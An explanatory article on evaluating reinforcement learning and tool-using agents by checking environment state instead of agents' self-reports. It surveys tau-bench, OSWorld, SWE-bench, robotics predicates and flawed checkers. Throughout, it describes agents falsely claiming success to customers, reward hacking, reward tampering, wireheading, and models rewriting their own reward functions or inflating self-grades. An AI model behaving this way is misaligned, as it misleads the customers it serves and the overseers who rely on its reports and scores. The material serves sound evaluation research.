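# Evaluating reinforcement learning agents by environment outcomes rather than self-report

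## What an agent's score can be based on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Classical agents play video games or steer robots. Many newer agents are language models with tools, so they can run code, edit files or change records as well as write text. In both cases somebody has to decide whether the agent did what its designers wanted, and the answer can depend on which evidence they check.

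*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card. The airline's database contains no record of this.

The agent stated in its self-report that the attempt succeeded, but the attempt failed according to the environment state, meaning the facts of the environment at a given moment (here, the records in the database). The reward depends on how the designers compute it. Suppose the airline bases the reward on the star rating that customers give at the end of a chat. This customer has just read that $686 is on its way and gives five stars, so the reward is high. In tau2-bench, the benchmark from which Advani drew the study's customer-service records, a program instead compares the final environment state with the task specification and gives a reward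 of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Under that rule, the attempt gets 0 because the refund is missing.

Designers can base the reward on the database, the customer's mood or the agent's own report, so the reward is not really a separate kind of evidence.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. At each time step the environment is in some state, which in the grid is the position of every object. The agent chooses an action, such as a move to the next cell, and the environment changes to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent also receives a reward, which in the grid is the number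 of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one complete run. Learning means looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode.

For the airline agent, the state is the contents of the booking system, the actions are messages and tool calls, and an episode is one conversation.

In the simple grid the agent sees the whole board, but the airline agent sees only the customer's messages and whatever its tools return. This is called partial observability. At each step the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may not reveal all of it, so it has to choose its actions from the history of its past observations and actions. Whatever computes the reward can have the same limitation. For example, the customer who gives the star rating sees the chat window but not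 the database.

That limitation is why the theory needs two rewards. The intended reward, R\*, is the one that would express what the designer wants. The observed reward, R, is the signal that the agent actually receives. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, separate the two by giving them different inputs (they write the observed reward as R with a tilde):

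- observed reward: R(o), a function of the observation o
- intended reward: R\*(s), a function of the true state s

The agent optimises only R, which depends on the observations o, and not R\*, which depends on the state s. R and R\* rise and fall together as long as the observations track the state. They can diverge when an action changes o but not s, such as sending a message that announces a refund that never happened.

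Everitt and colleagues point out that the textbook framework avoids this problem by assuming that a designer can assign rewards so that an agent which maximises them also completes the task. For most real tasks, nobody can write down R\* in full. An outcome check, which determines success from the environment state rather than the agent's words, approximates R\* more closely than a star rating does, but still imperfectly. For example, a correct database entry doesn't show whether the agent verified the customer's identity before making it.

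### Claims and outcomes

When an evaluator has both a self-report and an outcome check for each attempt, every attempt with a clear claim falls into one of four cells. This table uses invented counts for a hundred attempts by the airline agent.

| | Outcome check passes | Outcome check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | Correct success claim (60) | False success, or overclaim (20) |
| Agent claims failure | Underclaim (5) | Correct failure claim (15) |

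The success rate is 80% by self-report (top row) and 65% by the outcome check (left column). This 15-point gap understates the disagreement because the underclaims cancel some of the false successes. Claim and outcome conflict in 25 attempts, of which 20 are false successes and 5 are underclaims. If there were 20 underclaims instead of 5, the two rates would be equal even though 40 reports were wrong.

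"The rate of false success" is also ambiguous without a stated denominator. Here it is 20% of all attempts, 25% of success claims, or 57% of failures. Advani reports it as a share of failures, ranging from 3% in telecom support to nearly half in airline and retail service. A reader who mistook these figures for shares of all attempts would badly overestimate how often the agents mislead customers.

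Real data don't always fit into four cells. Advani sorted only the failed attempts by what the agent claimed, so the study has no count of underclaims. Of its 1,730 customer-service failures, 361 had closing messages too ambiguous to classify. In the study's other benchmark, AppWorld, agents do tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and payments, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the result. Advani reasonably left those two out, since a status that never varies carries no information about the attempt.

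"Overclaim" also has another meaning. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the transcripts, which record every tool call and its result. An agent overclaims in this sense if it says it read every file but left one unopened, even if its review caught every defect. This test checks what the agent did, whereas Advani's checks the final state of the environment. Checking the transcript suits file review because reading a file normally doesn't change its contents.

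### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking means getting high reward without doing the intended task, by whatever route. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the example of a drone that earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition in 2022, which *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarises: a proxy reward is unhackable relative to the true reward if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Write J(π; R) for the total reward that policy π can expect under R. Then R is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

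J(π′; R) > J(π; R) and J(π′; R\*) < J(π; R\*).

Switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes the agent perform worse. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree by this definition. The definition requires only that such a switch exists, not that any particular agent will find it.

Reward tampering is a narrower kind of reward hacking, in which the agent influences the reward process itself. Everitt and colleagues divide it into two types. In reward function tampering, the agent alters the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the feedback that trains it. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could potentially use it to set its own score. In input tampering, the agent leaves the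 program alone and corrupts the information that goes into it. Their example is a hypothetical self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The drone with the flat battery does neither, because it really is hovering near the users and the reward function correctly measures coverage, as it was built to do.

Most examples of tampering in the theoretical literature are hypothetical, but there is some experimental evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. In fewer than 1% of trials, the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which they had not been trained to do. According to the review, such an artificial training sequence may not arise naturally.

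The boundaries between these categories are less firm than the definitions suggest. Everitt and colleagues define tampering in terms of conditions the user assumed would hold, so an observer can't identify it from the agent's movements without knowing which parts of the environment count as the reward process. They also say early on that tampering excludes the "gaming" of a reward function, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead divides the field into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

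A good test case is a robot gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. Africa and Ting list this as ordinary reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues regard putting a picture in front of the camera as tampering, so they might well classify the gripper's behavior as tampering too.

"Wireheading" is the older and looser name for reward tampering. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word in 1969, but the idea goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that electric current to certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's later account of a rat that had gone 24 hours without food. The rat ran into an arm of a maze with mash at the end, stopped halfway, where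 the current came on, and never went to the food.

Authors in AI safety have since attached it to different things. Everitt and colleagues use it for changes to the reward program or its output. Africa and Ting use it for any manipulation of the measurement process. Their formal model is tighter than their verbal definition, because it keeps the reward formula fixed and lets the agent interfere only with the observations. An action a is "task-focused" in the model if

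O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′),

where O is the probability of an observation and s′ is the state after the action. Once the new state is known, in other words, knowing the action adds nothing to a prediction of what the reward function will see. Wireheading is the choice of an action that breaks this condition in order to raise the reward. That corresponds to input tampering, the half of the problem for which Everitt and colleagues do not use the word. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, for its part, lists reward tampering and wireheading as two separate categories. Two papers on "wireheading" may therefore have rather little in common.

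Distinguishing tampering from other kinds of hacking is useful in practice because they need different fixes. Africa and Ting argue that failures like the drone's require a better reward, while tampering requires a system in which the agent cannot control the reward signal at all. A more carefully written formula won't help if the agent can choose the inputs.

Self-deception here means that an agent replaces evidence about its success with a signal it controls. The term implies nothing about conscious belief. If the car with the GPS bug also navigates by that receiver, the false position that earns the reward leaves the car lost. Everitt and colleagues observe that the agent may need accurate information, which partly discourages tampering, but that this discouragement disappears when the reward function has a separate sensor. The delusion box is an extreme case, a thought experiment in which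 an agent gains complete control over the inputs to its reward function.

### Measuring and training

A score can be used to measure an agent or as the reward it learns from, and a bad basis for the score does different damage in each case. In the example of the hundred attempts, an airline that measures by self-report gets a score of 80%, while its database supports only 65%. This mistake may be expensive, but it doesn't change the agent's behavior, and anyone who later queries the database can correct the figure.

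Suppose the airline trains the agent on self-report, with a reward of 1 for claiming success and 0 for admitting failure. The 20 false successes earn as much as the 60 real ones, and the 15 correct admissions earn nothing. The easiest way for the agent to raise its average is to claim success in those 15 cases and in the 5 underclaims too. Its score then reaches 100% without any additional refunds in the database, so training has increased the measurement error.

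Africa and Ting tested this on two small language models that graded their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models graded themselves in response to the same prompt, but an external check set the reward. On a summarisation task, the models rewarded by their own grades raised those grades close to the maximum, while the quality of their summaries stayed very low. The models rewarded by the external check were also overconfident, but much less so.

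An agent trained on an outcome check cannot earn reward by falsely claiming success, but it also has no incentive to report failure honestly. If a refund does not go through, the agent scores 0 whether it admits the failure or claims success. Developers who want truthful reports as well as completed tasks have to reward truthfulness separately, or at least measure it.

The two roles also affect each other. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which a model learns during training, from specification gaming, in which a deployed model exploits flaws in its task. The paper suggests that reward hacking may often cause specification gaming. If so, a finished agent's test results partly reflect the score its developers trained it on, even when the test gives no reward.

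For this reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. In the strictest version, the evaluator computes a hidden performance function, which measures what the designer wants and is never shown to the agent. If the reward rises while the hidden score stays flat, the developers know that the agent is earning reward for something other than the task. But keeping a score out of the reward may not be enough for every agent. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model, aware of its situation, could inflate its self-grades to influence decisions about its deployment, even when the grades don't affect its reward. They did not test this possibility in their experiments, which used models of seven to eight billion parameters.

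## How evaluators check the state an agent leaves behind

A program has to compute the score, whether the evaluator hides it from the agent or uses it as the reward. Benchmarks for tool-using agents commonly use a program that reads the environment after the agent has finished. This program can be very short. Most of the effort goes into starting every attempt from the same state, reading the right records, and deciding in advance what a correct result looks like.

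For example, an online shop might ask a support agent to refund $45 on order 17 to the customer's card. The shop's database has a table of orders and a table of refunds. Three agents attempt the task on separate copies of the database, and each finishes by telling the customer that the $45 refund for order 17 is complete.

- Agent A sends this message and does nothing else.
- Agent B refunds $45 on order 17 to the card, but also cancels order 18.
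- Agent C refunds $45 on order 17 to a gift card.

### From reset to score

The evaluator first resets the environment to a known state. For the shop, this means loading a database in which the customer has paid for order 17, order 18 is open, and the refunds table is empty. If Agent A started from a database that still contained Agent B's refund, A could get credit for B's work.

Resetting is easy when the environment is small. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) has six simple apps, including a calendar and a messenger, whose contents fit into a few text files, so every run can start from a fresh copy. Resetting a whole desktop computer takes more work. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs each task on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can return to a saved snapshot. A separate snapshot for every task would take up gigabytes, so *OSWorld* restores a shared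 one and then runs a script that downloads the task's files and opens the right windows.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) test personal assistants on real calendar, email, notes and file applications in *STAGE-Claw*. Before they accept a task, a separate checking agent builds the task's environment twice from scratch and compares the results. It compares files using a hash, a short fingerprint of every file path and its contents, so changing a single character changes the hash.

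Next the agent acts, without access to the answer. Liang and colleagues write a task as

B = (q, E₀, G, R, V),

where q is the instruction, E₀ the initial environment, G the target final state, R the scoring rubric and V the program that verifies the result. The agent gets q and E₀, and the evaluator keeps the rest. The attempt ends when the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of steps. In tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the attempt ends when this simulated customer closes the conversation.

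The evaluator then has to freeze the environment and read its state. For the shop, that takes one database query. On a desktop, the agent's work may still be in an unsaved document, so Xie and colleagues first run a clean-up step that saves files or reopens applications. "Getter" functions then extract whatever the check needs, such as a finished spreadsheet or the browser's cookies. Some data takes more work to extract, such as the account details in the email program Thunderbird, which have to be decrypted first. If the right answer changes over time, as with a researcher's citation count, the getter looks it up at evaluation time.

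Finally, a program compares what it has read with the goal and turns the result into a score. Liang and colleagues write S_G for the set of acceptable final states, and the agent succeeds if its final state s_H belongs to that set. Specifying S_G is the hard part, and the definition leaves that open.

### Three ways to judge the same refund

The evaluator could define success for order 17 in several ways. A text-only check requires a final message announcing the refund. A predicate is a true-or-false condition on the environment state, and a loose one might be "a refund of 45 exists for order 17". Full state equality requires the whole database to match a goal database in which the refund to the card exists and nothing else has changed.

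| Check | Agent A (only says so) | Agent B (also cancels order 18) | Agent C (uses a gift card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Loose predicate | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full state equality | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The same three attempts therefore have a success rate of 100%, 67% or 0%, depending on the check. Only the equality check scores all three correctly, because no agent did exactly what the task required.

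Adding "to the card" to the predicate easily fixes the wrong result for Agent C. The wrong result for Agent B is harder to fix. The evaluator could add "and order 18 is still open", but another agent might cancel order 19 or change the customer's address, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage. Checking that the final database equals the goal database covers all of them because the goal database contains every record.

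But checking for equality only works if there is a single correct final state. If the shop's policy also allowed a replacement item, an agent that arranged one would fail despite serving the customer properly. The evaluator must also leave out fields that can differ between correct runs, such as the time of the refund and its ID number.

Requiring equality also gives all three agents zero, although B's customer has the money and A's doesn't. The evaluator could instead give a third of a point for each of three conditions: the refund exists, it goes to the card, and all other records are unchanged. B and C then get two thirds each. Agent A, which did nothing, still gets one third because the other records are unchanged. An evaluator who wants partial scores to measure progress would have to withhold that third until the refund exists.

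### Requiring one exact final state

OpenApps uses full equality. Its reward is

r = 1 if s_t = s_target, and 0 otherwise,

where s_t is the complete state of the apps at step t. Ullrich and colleagues considered two alternatives. Rewarding an agent for imitating a human demonstration would penalise other valid routes to the same result. Checking only for a particular change would miss side effects, such as an agent that buys the right flight but also sends the user's credit card details to a third party. Equality would catch that leak only if the state recorded it. The OpenApps state includes every message in the messenger, so a leak through that app would show up, but a check on any environment is blind to effects outside the recorded state.

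The fifteen tasks in OpenApps are simple, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, so the exact target is easy to write down. Customer service is harder because the final database depends on what the customer asks for and agrees to. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the simulated customer instructions so specific that the shop's policy allows only one outcome.

In one task by Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to her credit card. To find and fix ambiguities in such instructions, Yao and colleagues repeatedly ran an agent on each task, read what happened and rewrote the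 text. They ran each retail task more than 40 times.

The reward in tau-bench is a product:

r = r_action × r_output.

The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needs, which here is the two amounts "54.04" and "41.64". If either factor is 0, the reward is 0. tau-bench therefore checks the agent's text for facts the customer requested, and a claim of success adds nothing to the reward.

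An agent can receive a reward of 1 without following the policy. Yao and colleagues describe an agent that makes the return without first getting the explicit confirmation the policy requires. The database ends up the same either way, as it does with the missing identity check in the airline example.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept both the database check and the communication check for the airline and retail tasks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports a separate rate for each check on these tasks. This is more informative than reporting only the product of the two scores, which is the same whether an agent changed the wrong booking or forgot to mention the flight time.

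### Testing for particular facts

For their new telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues replaced database equality with predicates, which test conditions on the final state, such as whether the service status of the simulated customer's phone is "connected". The phone has its own database, and the agent may need to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode.

Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small parts, each consisting of functions that create a problem, functions that solve it, and assertions that must hold afterwards. For example, one function turns airplane mode on, another turns it off, and an assertion tests the connection. Before any agent attempts a task, a program tests the check by creating the problem, applying the solution and confirming that all the assertions hold. It also confirms that the task remains unsolved until every part of the solution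 is in place. By combining 15 groups of problems, they generated 2,285 tasks, of which they used 114. The check has the same weakness as in the refund example, because an agent that fixed the phone but also changed the customer's plan would pass unless an assertion covered the plan.

AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated personal apps, addresses that weakness. *ProST* (2025) describes its check as hand-written assertions about the final database. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the tests cover unintended changes as well as task completion. For order 17, such a check could require exactly one new refund, with the right amount and destination, and no change to any other table. It would fail all three agents, as an equality check does, but the evaluator could relax it for fields where several values are acceptable.

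A desktop computer has too much state to compare all of it with an expected result, since opening an application can change many files unrelated to the task. Xie and colleagues therefore wrote a check for each of their 369 tasks, using 134 different evaluation functions. One tests whether the browser still has any cookies from Amazon, and another tests whether a table has the right contents. Each check took about two hours of work to develop and examine.

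Thirty of these tasks are impossible, for example because the user has asked for a feature that doesn't exist. The agent succeeds on them by choosing a special action called FAIL. The agent's own declaration determines the score on these tasks, but only because the evaluators already know that the tasks are impossible. An agent that declared every task impossible would still score about 8%, compared with 12% for the best agent in the original paper.

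The choice between strict and partial scoring matters more for longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. Its evaluators test the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which the agent can reach in any order. The best agent in the paper, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks but had an average partial score of 54.8%. The full-completion rate is more useful for deciding whether to let the agent file claims unsupervised, because a single wrong amount makes a claim incorrect. The partial score is more useful to a developer checking whether a new version gets further than the old one.

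Some parts of a task can't be checked with a simple rule, such as whether an email is appropriate to its context. For these, *OSWorld 2.0* uses a judge model, a language model that inspects the result and decides whether it is acceptable by answering yes-or-no questions from a checklist. The judge model accounts for about 11.5% of the total score and no more than half of the score for any one task.

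### Running the tests of a software project

For programming tasks, the evaluator can often use tests that already exist. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each problem consists of a report, typically of a bug, and a copy of the project from before its developers fixed it. The agent must produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. The evaluator applies the patch and runs the tests, all of which must pass.

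The tests come from the developers who made the original fix. Jimenez and colleagues ran them on each project before and after that fix, and kept a problem only if at least one test went from failing to passing, because a test that already passed before the fix can't show that the bug was fixed. A median of 51 further tests per problem check that the rest of the software still works. In the shop example, the fail-to-pass test checks that the refund exists, and the other tests check that order 18 is still there.

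This approach allows for many correct answers because the tests run the software and check its behavior. An agent can fix the bug in a different file from the one the original developers changed and still pass. But about 60% of the problems have only one fail-to-pass test to show whether the agent fixed the bug, and that test is sometimes a poor one.

### Predicates for simulated robots

Robots don't usually come with a test suite. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that someone has to build the system that judges whether the robot succeeded. This is much easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen, because the evaluator can read the exact position of every object, as well as quantities that the robot's own sensors don't provide.

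Equality is useless here, since positions are continuous and no robot will ever put a cup down at precisely the target coordinates. Evaluators use predicates with tolerances instead. *BiDex-100* (2026) defines a predicate as a function

φ(s_t; args, ε) → {0, 1},

where s_t is the simulator state, args names the objects involved and ε is the tolerance. Its predicate "inside", for instance, is true when an object's centre lies within a certain horizontal radius and height range. A drawer is "open" when its joint has moved past a threshold. Designers can combine such conditions in a specialised language like BDDL, which *MESA* (2026) describes as a way to specify a task's initial and goal states through logical predicates.

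*Phantom Success* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example from a task in which a robot must place an object on a stand. The check requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received the command to open. It does not test the object's height or whether it touches the stand, and Song and colleagues found that it accepts a mouse still held in the air.

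The Agent B problem also arises in robotics benchmarks. *ManipScope* (2026) counts a task that requires moving an object as a success only if the object moves more than 5 cm and further than any of the distractor objects around it. This rule should keep a robot from getting credit merely for sweeping everything across the table. In *BiDex-100*, some predicates check for forbidden states, and if the robot enters one even briefly, that part of the task fails permanently. A check of the final state alone would miss a robot that knocks over a glass and then stands it up again.

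The timing of the check also matters. According to Song and colleagues, the benchmarks they examined end an attempt as soon as the conditions hold, so a stack of blocks can count as a success while it is already toppling. Tasks that involve balance need a condition that must hold for some time. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses states and events during the attempt as well as at the end, and it doesn't count an agent's statement that it has finished as proof of success. Yang, Li and colleagues observed agents that stopped correcting an unfinished task because they took it to be complete.

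### An experiment with simulated changes

These checks cost far more than reading an agent's final message. Liang and colleagues estimate that each of their 40 tasks took one to two hours and $35 to $40 to build, even though an AI agent did most of the building. That expense raises the question of how much the real environment adds.

Researchers created a "virtual" version of each task, in which the agent describes the expected changes in text instead of making them in the real tools. For example, the agent could write out an event instead of adding it to the calendar. The researchers ran two models on the real and virtual versions and scored the results out of 100.

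| Version of the tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool states | 59.78 | 59.74 |
| Textual outputs | 66.71 | 64.57 |
| Difference | +6.93 | +4.83 |

Both models scored higher when they only had to produce text. Liang and colleagues conclude that evaluating outputs alone can overestimate an agent's performance, because it misses failures such as invalid writes and missing files. On the main benchmark, 95.4% of unsuccessful runs across all 11 models involved missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to real tools, which fits this explanation. Many of those runs also had other faults, such as wrongly formatted files, so the tool failures may not have been what made them fail.

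The experiment is suggestive, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. With 40 tasks, one task going from 0 to 100 raises the average by 2.5 points, so three such tasks would more than account for the larger difference. Liang and colleagues also divide the differences by cause, but those figures don't add up to the overall gain unless scores fell substantially on other tasks. The overall averages are therefore the safer evidence.

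The comparison is also confounded, because the virtual version changes both what the agent has to do and what the evaluator reads. Describing a calendar event is easier than creating one, since the agent may lack permission or use a date format that the calendar rejects. The experiment is still useful because it measures how much of the score depends on being able to carry out a change as well as describe it. But it doesn't measure how often a text-only check would wrongly pass an agent that had tried to do the real task. To measure that, an evaluator would have to score the same attempts both ways, as in the refund table.

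Some of those failures may have causes other than the model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores also reflect permissions, the operating system and the software that connects the model to its tools. Whether the model caused a failure matters a lot to someone comparing two models, but hardly at all to a user who wants the event in the calendar.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

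One attempt per task also leaves open whether the agent would succeed again. Language models choose their words partly at random, and so does a simulated customer, so the same agent can complete a refund on Monday and botch it on Tuesday. Evaluators who repeat each task can report two quite different quantities:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

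Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for tau-bench because customer service needs consistency. A shop can't issue several different refunds and then keep the best one. The older pass@k suits tasks like programming, where a developer can generate ten solutions, run the tests and keep one that works.

To estimate either quantity, the evaluator runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes c. The estimates are

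pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The first formula is less mysterious than it looks. It takes every possible group of k attempts and calculates the share of groups in which all of them succeeded. The second does the same for groups in which all of them failed, and subtracts that share from 1.

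Suppose two agents each attempt two tasks four times. The steady agent succeeds in all four attempts at the first task and in none at the second. The erratic agent succeeds three times at the first task and once at the second. Four attempts form six possible pairs. For the erratic agent's first task, three pairs contain two successes and none contains two failures, so pass^2 is 50% and pass@2 is 100%. For its second task, no pair contains two successes and three contain two failures, so pass^2 is 0% and pass@2 is 50%. Averaging over both tasks gives the following results.

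| | Average success rate | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic agent | 50% | 25% | 75% |

Reporting only the average would hide the difference between the steady agent and the erratic one. The erratic agent scores higher on pass@2 but lower on pass^2. The steady agent may well be easier to deploy, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

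Evaluators need repeated runs to measure pass^k, because raising the average success rate to the power of k can give a badly wrong estimate. In the tau-bench experiments of 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row would be about 2%. The measured pass^8 was much higher, about 25%, though still far below the single-attempt rate. Tasks probably differ in difficulty, so the model solved some almost every time and others hardly ever.

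Repeating a task in an identical environment can still make an agent look more dependable than it is. Ullrich and colleagues ran more than 10,000 attempts with seven agents while varying the appearance and contents of the apps, for example by using a dark theme, a hard-to-read font or German text. Success rates were fairly stable within one version of the apps but often varied widely between versions. The average success rate of Kimi-VL-3B, a small model, ranged from 4% to 63% across versions.

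## When a check of the final state gives the wrong verdict

Repeated runs average out luck, but they can't correct a faulty check, because it makes the same mistake every time. It can pass an attempt in which the agent didn't do the task (a false pass) or fail one in which the agent did (a false fail). The loose predicate for order 17 produced a false pass because it checked for Agent B's refund but didn't check order 18, which had been cancelled. An agent that sends a replacement item, as the shop's policy allows, gets a false fail if the goal database contains only a refund. Agents sometimes exploit weak checks on purpose, but both errors also happen when an agent is trying to do the task.

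### Faults in ten popular benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from published bug reports, their own experience and a study of 17 well-known benchmarks. The checklist separates two conditions:

- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
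- Outcome validity: an attempt passes if and only if the agent completed the task.

They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, OSWorld, tau-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA and WebArena. Seven had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. All ten fell short in how they reported results, but this is a milder criticism because that part of the checklist covers everything from statistical significance to baseline comparisons.

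The best-known example comes from tau-bench, where some customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the goal database is identical to the starting one, and an agent that sends only empty replies passes. These tasks make up 6% of the retail set and 38% of the airline set, so an agent that does nothing scores slightly higher on the airline tasks than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scores 35%.

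The database check is right in a sense, because the airline did want its database left unchanged. But a pass doesn't show that the agent looked up the ticket or understood the rules, and the customer never got an answer. Zhu and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of task validity in one place and list it under outcome checks in another, and both seem fair. An evaluator could report refusals separately from other tasks, or at least print the score of an agent that does nothing beside the tested agent's score.

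Other false passes come from checks that test too little. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and each program's output is compared with that of a reference version on random inputs. The inputs vary in their values but not in their shape or memory layout, so a program that would fail on other shapes can pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs from an earlier project and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

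They found a similar fault in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark they used to try out the checklist. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause with the command SLEEP and infers the contents from the delay. The check searched the database's log for a SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by putting one anywhere in its query, even if the database never executed it. Fixing this removed an overestimate of 32.5 points. A check that used a judge model also failed, on simple arithmetic. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the project for general readers, describes a WebArena task in which the agent gave a route's duration as "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

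Some checks in OSWorld instead failed agents that had done the task correctly. Some of the benchmark's tasks use live websites, and 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had broken because the sites had changed since its release. One check located a date through an internal label that the website had since removed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the broken tasks lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate holds only if the agent would have passed all 13 broken tasks.

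The checklist has three requirements for checks that compare states, which fit the refund example well. The goal must include every state a successful agent could reach, so a permitted replacement item would pass. The comparison must cover records that should stay the same, which catches Agent B. The goal must also be complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to produce it, which rules out tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing.

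Benchmark builders still use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through it item by item and identifies the benchmark's main gap as the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

### Tests that reject correct work

Even if no website changes, a check can reject correct work because its designer didn't think of every acceptable result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a tau-bench conversation in which a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket. The agent refuses because the policy doesn't allow it, and also refuses to move the flight to another day. It then offers her a new booking for $186, which the policy allows, and she accepts.

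The simulated customer happens to end the conversation in the same message, so the agent has no chance to make the booking. The database stays unchanged and the agent gets full marks. If it had made the booking the customer wanted, it would have scored zero, because only a refusal would have matched the goal database.

Robotics has the same problem. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed attempts in OpenRUA, a project in which language models write programs for robots. About a quarter of these failures involved a success condition that the instruction never mentioned or a predicate that contradicted the instruction.

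In programming, careful human review has not removed these errors. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems from this set that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

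In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For example, one problem was to improve a diagram tool, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description. An agent that made the improvement without using that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

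The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 often failed them. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. This sample is good for finding false fails but poor for finding false passes, which are more likely among the 362 unaudited problems that o3 solved reliably.

If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to improve. But some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible, and OpenAI found 31 such cases for GPT-5.2. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. Flawed tests like this therefore favour models trained on the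 solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

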